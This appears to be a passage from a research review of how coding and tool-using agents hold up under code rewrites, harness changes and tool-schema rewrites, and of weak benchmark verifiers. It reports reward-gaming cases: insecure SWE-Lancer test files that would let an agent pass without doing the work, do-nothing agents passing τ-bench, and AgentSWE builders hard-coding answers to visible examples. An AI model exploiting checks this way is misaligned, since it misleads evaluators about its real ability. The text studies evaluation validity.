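Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely to see how the rewrites affected the agents. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the Openlibrary repository for a word from the issue and was misled by planted strings that contained it. In another, Opus noticed odd-looking code in the web browser Qutebrowser and tidied it up in several places while fixing the issue, though each extra edit could have broken something. MiniMax M2.5, working on the same project, looked through the version history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the rewrites, and undid them all before finishing.

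Kimi K2.5 made a different kind of mistake in Pytest, a testing tool. A test failed after Kimi's repair, and the code involved contained a log message that the generator had split in two. The model attributed the failure to the split string rather than to its own change, and submitted a wrong patch.

The coding agents in these runs read the new code, and it sometimes distracted or misled them. An agent can fail in this way without having memorised anything about the original repository. None of the runs showed anything like the habit that Gu and colleagues documented, where agents kept calling actions that no longer existed.

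### Where the small average misleads

Mahmud and colleagues found that more capable models did not consistently lose less across harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models in mini-SWE agent, at 0.2 points, and the largest in OpenCode, at 5.2. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest drop in the study in mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four models in OpenCode. Noise would change any ranking based on differences this small, but Qwen's shift of 5 points is more than twice the average drop. The researchers call this pattern a "jagged robustness frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, harness and workload.

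The losses are also unevenly spread. Three of the 26 issues account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop on SWE-bench Pro, an average of nearly 40 points on each of those three and 2 or 3 points on each of the others. The overall average could therefore understate the loss for a developer whose repository resembles one of the three.

Those issues are hard to identify in advance. With 20 runs on each side, a single issue needs a swing of around 25 points to reach statistical significance. Only 14 of the 432 agent-issue pairs reached it, which is no more than chance could produce. Some of the issues may therefore appear brittle only by chance.

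### Edits that developers make anyway

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. In their tests, an agent has to find a known security flaw in a C or C++ program. They had noticed that agents could succeed on one version of a program and fail on the next, even though a developer had made only a minor edit that left the flaw in place.

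To study this, they collected recurring edits from about 2,000 real code changes and sorted them into 48 kinds. They tested the 21 most frequent, which include moving repeated code into a shared function and replacing a chain of branches with a lookup table. A language model that was not given the flaw's location applied the edits to the test programs. They then rebuilt each program, ran its tests and compared its outputs with the original's on inputs gathered over 48 hours of automated testing.

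Across nine combinations of model and harness, the mean success rate fell 13.7 points, from 32.8% on the original programs to 19.1% on the edited ones. Zhu and colleagues also tried six artificial rewrites from earlier research, such as renaming variables and inserting dead code. These lowered the rate by 5.9 points, to 26.9%.

Stronger agents were not spared. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. GPT-6 Sol, which the team ran in three harnesses, lost a similar share of its successes in each:

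| Harness for GPT-6 Sol | Original programs | Edited programs | Drop | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% | 21.1 points | 40% |
| Claude Code | 30.0% | 16.7% | 13.3 points | 44% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 20.0% | 11.5% | 8.5 points | 43% |

The best combination still scored highest after the edits, but it lost the most points. A shortage of time or money doesn't explain the losses. With four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex still did about 20 points worse on edited programs, and repeating each task up to nine times hardly changed the gap. A closer look at its failures found that it had submitted a wrong answer in 80% of them and run out of budget in the other 20%.

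Zhu and colleagues probably overestimate the drop, because they kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original program. If an agent can solve some versions of a program and not others, this selection favours programs whose original version happens to suit the agent, and almost any edit will then make the task harder for it. Success also fell when the team applied four of the edits in reverse, as one would expect if the original versions happened to suit the agent. Mahmud and colleagues selected issues that Opus 4.5 could solve, so their sample is biased the same way. Such selection can exaggerate the average loss, but it could not create one if agents did equally well on every version.

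The sample also seems small, because the success rates for single kinds of edit are nearly all multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be with ten tasks run three times each. The consistent results across nine combinations show that many agents struggle with these edited programs, but they are weaker evidence about other programs.

Part of the contrast with Mahmud and colleagues comes from the kind of edit, since natural edits did more than twice as much harm as artificial ones on the same tasks. But even with artificial edits, agents here lost 18% of their successes, against less than 3% in the repair study. The task may matter as well. A coding agent given a bug report knows what is wrong and often has clues about where to look, whereas these agents received only the code and had to choose where to search.

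### The same model in another harness

Changing the harness can affect scores much more than rewriting code does, even when the tasks and the verifier stay the same. A striking example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations.

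| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026) also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score required a special setup. Announcements don't always make this clear. In *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, OpenAI lists the earlier model's 99.9% among its headline results. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical response published the day that model was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but said the key question was how robust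 its ability is.

The standard harness withholds the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent has to reconstruct from its notes what it had already worked out, like the agents of May and colleagues whose variables disappeared between turns. Any player would find the games harder that way, so the gap is not evidence of a shortcut. But the figures show that an agent with a perfect score can lose 30 points on the same games when the software around it changes.

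Harnesses matter in everyday work too, but less. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks modelled on requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant that a whole group can reach, afford and eat at, using files that include an outdated listing. The paper reports 84,600 attempts, each of which passes only if it meets every requirement of its task.

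The choice of harness hardly changed the average pass rate, which was between 42.2% and 44.7% in every harness for the 18 models that ran in all five. But the median gap between an individual model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points, and among the five highest-scoring models it was 9.6. Within a single harness, the best and worst of those five models typically differed by 7.9 points, so for a user choosing among them, the harness mattered about as much as the model.

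| Pass rate (%) | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 38.1 | 49.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 19.6 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code. MiMo-V2.6-Pro gets its highest score in the harness where Muse Wonder Full gets its lowest.

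Some of this spread is noise. Each score comes from 900 attempts, so chance alone could separate the best and worst of five identical harnesses by up to about 4 points on average. Agents are also inconsistent when nothing changes. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passes 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% all three times, although Koc notes that the language model grading the attempts may account for part of the difference. Noise on this scale is still too small to explain GPT-6 Astra's 10-point gap or Muse Wonder Full's 18-point gap.

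Other benchmarks also show small average changes but larger individual differences. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of delegated tasks, switching from a bare harness to the ones people use lowered success by an average of 0.05 points. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex. Two did better in Claude Code throughout, and one did better in Codex. The fourth, Seed2.1 Pro, did better in Codex for biology and chemistry but in Claude Code for physics.

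If models learned habits from their own developer's harness, they should score highest in it. Scores on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fit this idea. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness, while Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in the benchmark's harness. The ShellBench results fit less well. All five OpenAI models have their lowest scores in Claude Code, as expected, but GPT-6.2 Astra does almost as badly in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 does better in Hermes and OpenClaw than in Claude Code. Koc and colleagues also point out that each harness has its own prompt, tools and runtime, so comparing whole harnesses can't show which part makes the difference.

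An average change near zero is weak support for the view that capable agents lose little, because gains for some models cancel losses for others. A developer who tests an agent in the harness that suits it best and then deploys it in another should expect a loss. Changing the harness can also affect an agent's basic judgement. In one *MultiVerse* task, GPT-5.6 Sol needed information that only the user had. It asked the user in the bare harness, but in OpenClaw it made more than 150 tool calls looking for the information elsewhere.

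## The view that the checks are too weak

A third view is that many agents that look brittle never did the task properly, even in the original environment, and passed because the verifier was weak. The first two views assume that an agent with a high score could do the original task, and concern how much of that ability survives a change. Most of the evidence for the third view comes from audits of whether benchmark scores are valid, and the auditors seldom tested agents in changed environments.

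### False passes, shortcuts and exploits

A false pass is a wrong result that the verifier accepts. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, an agent had to work out how long a route takes. It answered "45 + 8 minutes" and got credit, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on the ddkang blog, attributes the error to the language model that does part of WebArena's grading.

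An agent can also reach a right result by a method that won't work elsewhere, as the memorising policy did in the refund shop. One task in SWE-bench Verified has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, while solving the task, recalled that version 4.1 of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. That memory would not help with a company's private code.

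An exploit is different again, because the agent earns its reward by interfering with the check instead of doing the task. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not store its test files securely, so an agent could have passed every test without doing any of the work.

Better grading would catch the WebArena answer, and better security would close the hole in SWE-Lancer. Neither would flag GPT-5.2's solution, because the tests correctly accepted it.

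### An agent that does nothing

The verifier in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, compares the final database with the expected one and sometimes checks the agent's replies for required text. In some tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. An agent that quits immediately also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

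Renaming every tool wouldn't lower that agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks, so weak checks can make a useless agent look perfectly robust. This matters for the small losses that Rabanser and colleagues measured on 26 of the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for that subset lists the faults that led to tasks being excluded, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. It doesn't mention tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so the subset may still include some.

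The ddkang post covers ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had checks that did not reliably indicate success. Unit tests added to SWE-bench exposed bugs that the original tests had missed, and changed the leaderboard positions of 41% of agents on SWE-bench Lite and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. But in OSWorld, a test of computer use, some checks were written for older versions of websites, so they marked correct actions as wrong and the benchmark underestimated agents' performance by 28 percentage points.

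Researchers have since repaired many of the τ-bench tasks. In *SABER*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) corrected the airline and retail sets after finding contradictory booking policies and ambiguous instructions, such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer with several cards. The maintainers drew on that analysis for more than 75 fixes, according to the *tau2-bench* project page. They released the corrected tasks in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench and marked the original version as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. These fixes make the expected outcomes more accurate. But comparing the final database with the expected one still can't distinguish a considered refusal from inaction, so a verifier for such tasks also has to examine what the agent looked up or told the customer.

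### Tools that don't do what they advertise

Even careful verification usually relies on the simulated tools working correctly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether they do by turning each tool's advertised behaviour into an executable contract, a set of conditions that a computer can check.

One of their examples is refuel_data, a tool in τ²-bench that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its description tells the agent that the line must be active. The audit of this tool ran as follows:

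1. A contract author rewrites the promise as a condition on the database: before the call, the line's status is "Active". If it isn't, the tool must return an error and change nothing.
2. A program searches the simulated database for a case that breaks the condition, and finds a customer with a suspended line.
3. The program records the database, calls the tool to add 40 GB to that line, and records the database again.
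4. It compares the two records with the contract. The tool should have refused, but it added the data and drafted a bill for $80.

The benchmark's code does contain the missing check, but as a comment, so it never runs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools that are supposed to change something, taken from four benchmarks, and confirmed seven defects. A τ²-bench tool cancels flight reservations without releasing the seats. In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, a car rental tool leaves the end time out of the booking but includes it in the confirmation.

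The most serious example is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent tries to add something to a patient's record, the harness checks the format of the request and replies that it executed successfully, but doesn't change the record. The paper explains this simplification, but the agent isn't told. Half of the 300 cases require such a write, and their graders look for the success message in the transcript without checking the record.

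Published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across twelve models. The rates measure whether an agent sent the right request, which is a real skill, but not whether any patient's record was correct at the end. A cautious agent that read the record back would find its change missing.

How much the other defects affect scores is less clear. None of the reference solutions in τ²-bench triggers either of its two defects. To see what would happen if an agent did, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered 1,120 reference solutions so that each suspended the phone line, added data and then reactivated the line. The verifier gave every one full reward. After the researchers repaired the tool, the verifier failed all 1,120. An agent trained with the faulty tool could learn that adding data to a suspended line works, and then fail at a company whose software blocks it. But nobody has shown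 how often agents use that sequence of actions.

The audit probably missed some defects too. The researchers planted 51 faults in real tools, and their automated checker caught only 11, mostly because its trial calls never exposed the fault. They found most of the real defects by reading the code.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaner version of an earlier benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its first reason was that the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions the problem description did not mention. One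 set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. The two problems make each other worse, because an overly strict test can reward memorisation. If a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, a model that has memorised the name will pass, while a model that solves the problem from the description may fail.

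Most of these flaws cause false failures, not false passes, which seems to count against the view that the checks are too weak. But OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, where false passes are hard to find. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn the recommendation. False passes are only part of the problem. Human reviewers found tests that would accept incomplete repairs in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%.

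### Would a maintainer merge it?

Tests may also be the wrong standard. Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge a change into the main code, and they can reject one that passes every test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

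They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. METR based that adjustment on their reviews of human patches that the projects had already merged, of which they accepted only 68%. With the adjustment, the agents' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the first two suggest a false pass, since a badly written patch may still do what the user asked. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

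The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their judgement into grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. One type of check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately incomplete solution, and also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to check that it passes.

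Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. In Cognition's results, SWE-2's score fell much further, from 50.0% to 23.9%, and its rank fell from third to sixth of the eight models compared. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter grading explains only part of the decline. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

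Some of these criteria concern how well code will work after later changes. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result looks the same to a user, but if a developer later redirected the function's output, the first line of each long warning would be separated from the rest. The criterion detects this kind of brittle code, but it doesn't test whether the agent would cope with a renamed editing tool.

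### Agents built around two examples

The clearest support for the view comes from *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents. The coding agent, or "builder", receives a written requirement and two example cases. The requirement might call for an agent that translates scientific PDFs or analyses a database. The builder can submit its work up to ten times, and gets a score and feedback on the two examples each time. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six new cases that cover parts of the requirement the examples leave out.

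Five models each built agents for ten requirements, for a total of 50 runs. In eleven runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those eleven agents averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

Wang and colleagues don't separate crashes from other failures for the eleven agents, but they report outcomes for nearly all the runs. Of 270 executions on new cases, 51.5% exited with an error, 5.6% ran out of time, 1.1% failed another basic check, and the remaining 41.9% were graded. Ungraded executions score zero, so the graded ones must have averaged about 27. Crashes explain much of the low scores, but the executions that were graded also did badly.

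In a second experiment, with more time for each case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built agents for all ten requirements. They averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the new cases, a fall of about 39 points. A third of the executions on new cases produced no valid result. If those scored zero, the rest averaged about 47, and invalid results would account for roughly 16 points of the fall and poor but valid results for the other 23.

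The two causes overlap, however, because fitting the examples too closely can make an agent crash. Qwen3.6 built a database agent that scored as high as 99 on the examples. It was a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. It looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for them. On the new cases, it stopped almost instantly six times, five because it found none of the phrases and one because it looked for a table that didn't exist. All six appear in the log as crashes, but a better-engineered script with the same design would have had no answer either.

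In another part of the benchmark, builders had to improve a working agent. Wang and colleagues kept each builder's highest-scoring version. These versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on new cases from the same pool. In 14 of 25 runs, the researchers found that builders had fitted the agent to particular visible cases. Luck also contributed, since in 19 runs the chosen version led the next best by no more than one solved case.

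A check on two examples is a very weak verifier, but adding more examples may not solve the problem. In a small experiment on two of the requirements, going from no examples to two raised the average score on new cases by about 30 points. Going from two to four didn't help with one requirement and lowered the score on the other, though each figure comes from only three builds. Better feedback isn't always enough either, because the builder may fail to fix a fault that the check has found. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to an existing agent, the feedback named a requirement that the agent violated, and the final version still violated it.

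### What weak checks can and can't explain

False passes lower the value of a score, but they don't automatically produce a drop when the environment changes. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, f the share of its failures that the verifier passes, and r the share of its successes that the verifier rejects. Then

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

If f and r are the same in the original environment and the variant, it follows that

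measured drop = (1 − f − r) × real drop.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks in the original environment and 40% in the variant, and the verifier passes 30% of failures and rejects no successes. The measured scores are then 79% and 58%, so a true drop of 30 points is measured as 21. If the agent's true completion rate were the same in both environments, the measured scores would also be the same, however weak the verifier.

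False passes can create a drop in the score on their own only if they are more common in the original environment than in the variant. If an agent correctly completes half the tasks in both environments, but the verifier passes 40% of its failures in the original and none in the variant, the score falls from 70% to 50% with no loss of ability. Something like this happened to the AgentSWE builders, whose work had to satisfy only two visible examples at first and then faced a much wider check.

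Weak checks are a poor explanation for the results of Gu and colleagues' renaming experiments. The experiments left the scoring unchanged, so wrong work should pass about as often as before. The calls to old action names also suggest a different cause. Similarly, Mahmud and colleagues used the same tests on the original and rewritten repositories. Weak tests may have hidden part of the small loss in that study, but they are unlikely to have caused it.

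Even a perfect verifier can't detect a shortcut that works in the original environment. In the refund shop, for example, the reading and memorising policies make identical calls in the original environment. To tell a brittle agent from one that never did the task, an experimenter needs to apply the same strict verifier in both the original environment and a variant.

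## What happens when the same tools are presented differently

Developers often reorganise an agent's tools by merging two functions, adding a confirmation step or adopting a new naming scheme, without changing what the underlying software does. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested which of these changes do harm by presenting one set of tools in 32 ways, keeping the tasks and the strict verifier the same. Cosmetic edits, including new names, hardly affected most models, but regrouping the tools or splitting one action into several calls could reduce success to zero.

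### Nine ways to rewrite one tool

Suppose the online shop also has a tool called modify_order, which takes an order number, a delivery option (standard or express) and a quantity. To change order 4417 to two kettles sent by express, the agent writes a single call with those three values. Liu and colleagues define nine kinds of rewrite, which they call operators, and the table applies each to this invented tool.

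| Family | Operator | What the agent has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Regrouping tools | Merge | A call to one big tool, "shop", with modify_order as the value of its "operation" field |
| | Split | A call to modify_order_express, with only the order number and quantity |
| Changing how one tool is written | Nest arguments | The original call, with the three values inside an "options" object |
| | Rename | A call to orders_modify_order, or to a code such as fn_82c1 |
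| | Strip descriptions | The original call, but the tool list no longer explains it |
| | Reorder arguments | The original call, but the tool list gives the quantity first |
| Spreading one action over several calls | Transaction | One call to open a transaction, one to set each value and one to commit |
| | Reference resolution | A call that turns "my kettle order" into a reference code, then modify_order with that code |
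| | Schema discovery | A call that lists the order functions and their arguments, then a general "invoke" call |

Several operators have more than one version. A merge can combine all of a domain's functions or only small groups of them, and a split can use numerical ranges, with one tool for quantities below ten and another for the rest. The 32 variants are the original schema and 31 rewrites.

### Translating the calls back

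An adapter translates the agent's calls back into the original actions. With a merged tool, the adapter reads the operation field and runs modify_order. With a transaction, it stores each value and runs modify_order only when the agent commits. Different sequences of calls can lead to the same action. For example, the agent may set the quantity before the delivery option, or recover from a rejected call.

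The equivalence check uses the same adapter, D. Liu and colleagues convert each task's reference solution a\* into a sequence of calls τ\* in the new schema, and accept the rewrite only if

D(τ\*) = a\*.

About 50,000 such checks found three programming errors before the models were tested and none afterwards. The checks are good evidence that every task can still be solved.

The tasks come from twelve simulated domains, such as home security, car navigation and calendars, with 168 functions in total. In the original schema, an agent sees only the 13 to 18 tools for the relevant domain. Of the 2,748 requests, 585 need one action and the rest need two to six. A language model rewrote the requests as chatty messages with irrelevant remarks, but kept the values the agent needs. The verifier requires an exact match with the reference actions, but an agent that writes an invalid call gets an error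 and can try again.

Nine open-weight models with 4 to 35 billion parameters attempted all 32 variants. Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted 13 of them.

### Merging does far more harm than splitting

Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, and a single model can cover most of that range. Gemma-4-12B, for example, completed 79% of the tasks with the original tools and none when each domain's functions were merged into one tool.

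Splitting tools had little effect on most models, even when it produced more than ten times as many. Full merging lowered success by a median of 19 points according to Liu and colleagues, although their results for individual models give a median of 17. The loss also depends on how the merged tool takes its arguments:

- **Flat:** an operation field, plus a separate field for every argument of every function.
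- **Nested:** an operation field, plus one object that holds the arguments of whichever function the agent chose.
- **Union:** no operation field, but one object per function, of which the agent fills in exactly one.

| Model | Original score (%) | Drop, flat | Drop, nested | Drop, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 41 | 45 | 74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | 70 | 73 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 17 | 19 | 36 |
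| Qwen2.5-14B | 77 | 22 | 41 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | 1 | 33 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 5 | 28 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | 79 | 55 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83 | 4 | 61 | 6 |

No form works well for every model. Gemma fails completely with the flat form but does well with the union form, while Qwen3-4B does worst with the union form. The two Qwen3.5 models, the newest of the nine, lose more than 60 points with the nested form and very little with the others. The nested form lists the arguments of all the functions without separating them by function, so some of the losses with it may come from missing information.

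How functions are grouped into tools also affects scores. In one experiment, the researchers divided all 168 functions among twelve merged tools. Seven of eight models scored 6 to 46 points higher when each tool held the functions of one domain than when the functions were assigned at random. Giving the merged tools informative names instead of neutral ones such as group_01 added at most 10 points.

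### Cosmetic changes and longer tool lists

Nesting the arguments of a single tool, removing descriptions or changing the order of arguments changed the score of each of the nine models by at most 4 points. Replacing function names with meaningless codes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but changed the other models' scores by no more than 3 points. Names and descriptions carry much of the same information, so most models can manage with either one.

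Tajdini and colleagues found much the same when they replaced every tool and argument name in 2,501 single-turn BFCL tasks with a neutral identifier but kept the descriptions. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 63.7% to 61.5% and Qwen3.5-4B from 84.2% to 82.0%.

One rename in the study by Liu and colleagues coincided with a larger drop, but nearly all of it came from a longer list of tools. When they put each function's domain in front of its name, they also showed the agent all 168 tools at once, and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 70%. With the same long list and the original names, the model scored 71%.

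Long lists were also the weak point of both closed models, which did poorly with the variants that exposed all 168 functions, either as separate tools with prefixed names or as twelve merged tools. Each model's score varied by 32 points between its best and worst schema. Each model ran only once per variant, but that range is much too large to be noise over 2,748 tasks.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, also compared edits to a tool with additions to the list. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations in which the model had to make one correct tool call. Renaming or reordering parameters lowered the score by 0.7 points, and adding outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions lowered it by 1.3. Adding one distracting tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7. However, each conversation originally came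 with a single tool, so the distractor introduced a choice between tools. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when a list grows from 20 tools to 21.

### When one action takes several calls

Two of the multi-call protocols, transactions and schema discovery, caused the largest losses in most older models. Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. Six of the seven older models scored between 3% and 29% with schema discovery. The two Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84% with both protocols.

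The older models often understood the protocol but didn't keep to it. The same six models followed schema discovery correctly at least two-thirds of the time when given simple, isolated instructions, and Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol 97% of the time.

An extra tool call does not always lower an agent's score. With reference resolution, the agent has to look up a code before it can act, yet Qwen3-4B scored 77%. Liu and colleagues report that the models that could handle the lookup did at least as well as they did with the original tools.

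### The same rewrites on existing benchmarks

Simulated home appliances are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents, so Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. Besides τ²-bench and BFCL, they used AutomationBench, with tools from the automation company Zapier, and MCP-Atlas, with tools from several separate servers. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B, where negative numbers are gains.

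| Points lost | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original score* | *78* | *47* | *73* | *53* | *54* |
| Full merging | 16 | 30 | 67 | 44 | 26 |
| One merged tool per class | 2 | 10 | 41 | 29 | 40 |
| Full splitting | 0 | −3 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Prefixed names | −8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| No descriptions | −2 | −5 | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| Transaction | 10 | 10 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
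| Schema discovery | 8 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 9 |

Merging again did the most harm. Descriptions mattered more here than in the simulated domains, especially on BFCL, whose tools are hard to use without them. The airline results are the least reliable because they come from only 50 tasks, with a standard error of 6 to 7 points.

The merging losses are surprisingly large, since the same model lost only one point from a flat merge in the simulated domains. The test conditions may explain part of the difference. In the simulated domains, an agent that wrote an invalid call received an error and could try again. On the four benchmarks, the software dropped the call without a message, so the agent could not correct it. Most real harnesses would report the error, so the losses there could be smaller.

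Coding agents seem less sensitive to how their tools are organised. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with six sets of tools for repairing software. One set had only a command line, four added tools such as a file editor or a search tool, and the last replaced the command line with Python. Across 11,700 runs, each model solved a similar share of the issues with every set.

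Consistency changed more. With the command line alone, Qwen3Coder-30B had a 2.0% probability of solving an issue in all nine attempts. Adding simple tools for searching, viewing and editing raised it to 9.4%. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, but by no more than about 3 percentage points. These are smaller changes than merging, because five of the six sets included the command line and an agent could ignore any added tool.

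### Seven ways to fail

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that assigns each failed run to the first category that fits:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Livelock | The agent retries or asks questions until it runs out of turns |
| Transaction handle | It breaks the transaction protocol, for example by never committing |
| Rejected and stuck | The environment rejects a call, and the agent completes too few actions |
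| Wrong class | It uses the merged tool for the wrong group of functions |
| Under-execution | It skips a required action, although no call was rejected |
| Over-execution | It takes extra actions or repeats one |
| Wrong arguments | It runs the right functions with a wrong value |

The type of failure depends mostly on the rewrite. With full merging, agents tend to have their calls rejected and get stuck, while transactions produce broken handles. With schema discovery, agents typically run the right functions with wrong values and get no error, so a developer who monitors only error messages would miss the problem. A few models have their own pattern. Qwen2.5-7B takes too many actions under almost every variant, and Gemma-4-12B loops when given a merged tool.

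The categories are approximate. In an audit of 150 failed runs, three language models labelled each run without seeing the program's label, and at least two of them agreed on 88% of the runs. The models could not identify broken transactions or rejected calls because the researchers had hidden the information that defines those categories. For the other five categories, the program's label matched the majority label in 77% of the runs that had one.

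### The right action in the old form

Some failed agents had chosen the right action but written the call in the wrong form. With the merged shop tool, for example, an agent might call modify_order directly. The adapter can identify the intended action, but the call is invalid because modify_order is now only a value of the operation field.

To count these failures, Liu and colleagues repeated the tests and let the adapter execute such calls instead of rejecting them. Under full merging, success rose by 69 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 38 for Qwen3-4B, recovering almost all of the 70 and 41 points they had lost. Both models had generally understood the request and found the right function but failed to use the merged tool.

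A little help often raised scores substantially. When the researchers forced only the first call of each run to follow the new schema, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 7% to 74% under full merging, and Gemma-4-12B rose from 0% to 50%. For Qwen3-4B, a single sentence explaining the merged tool added 28 points.

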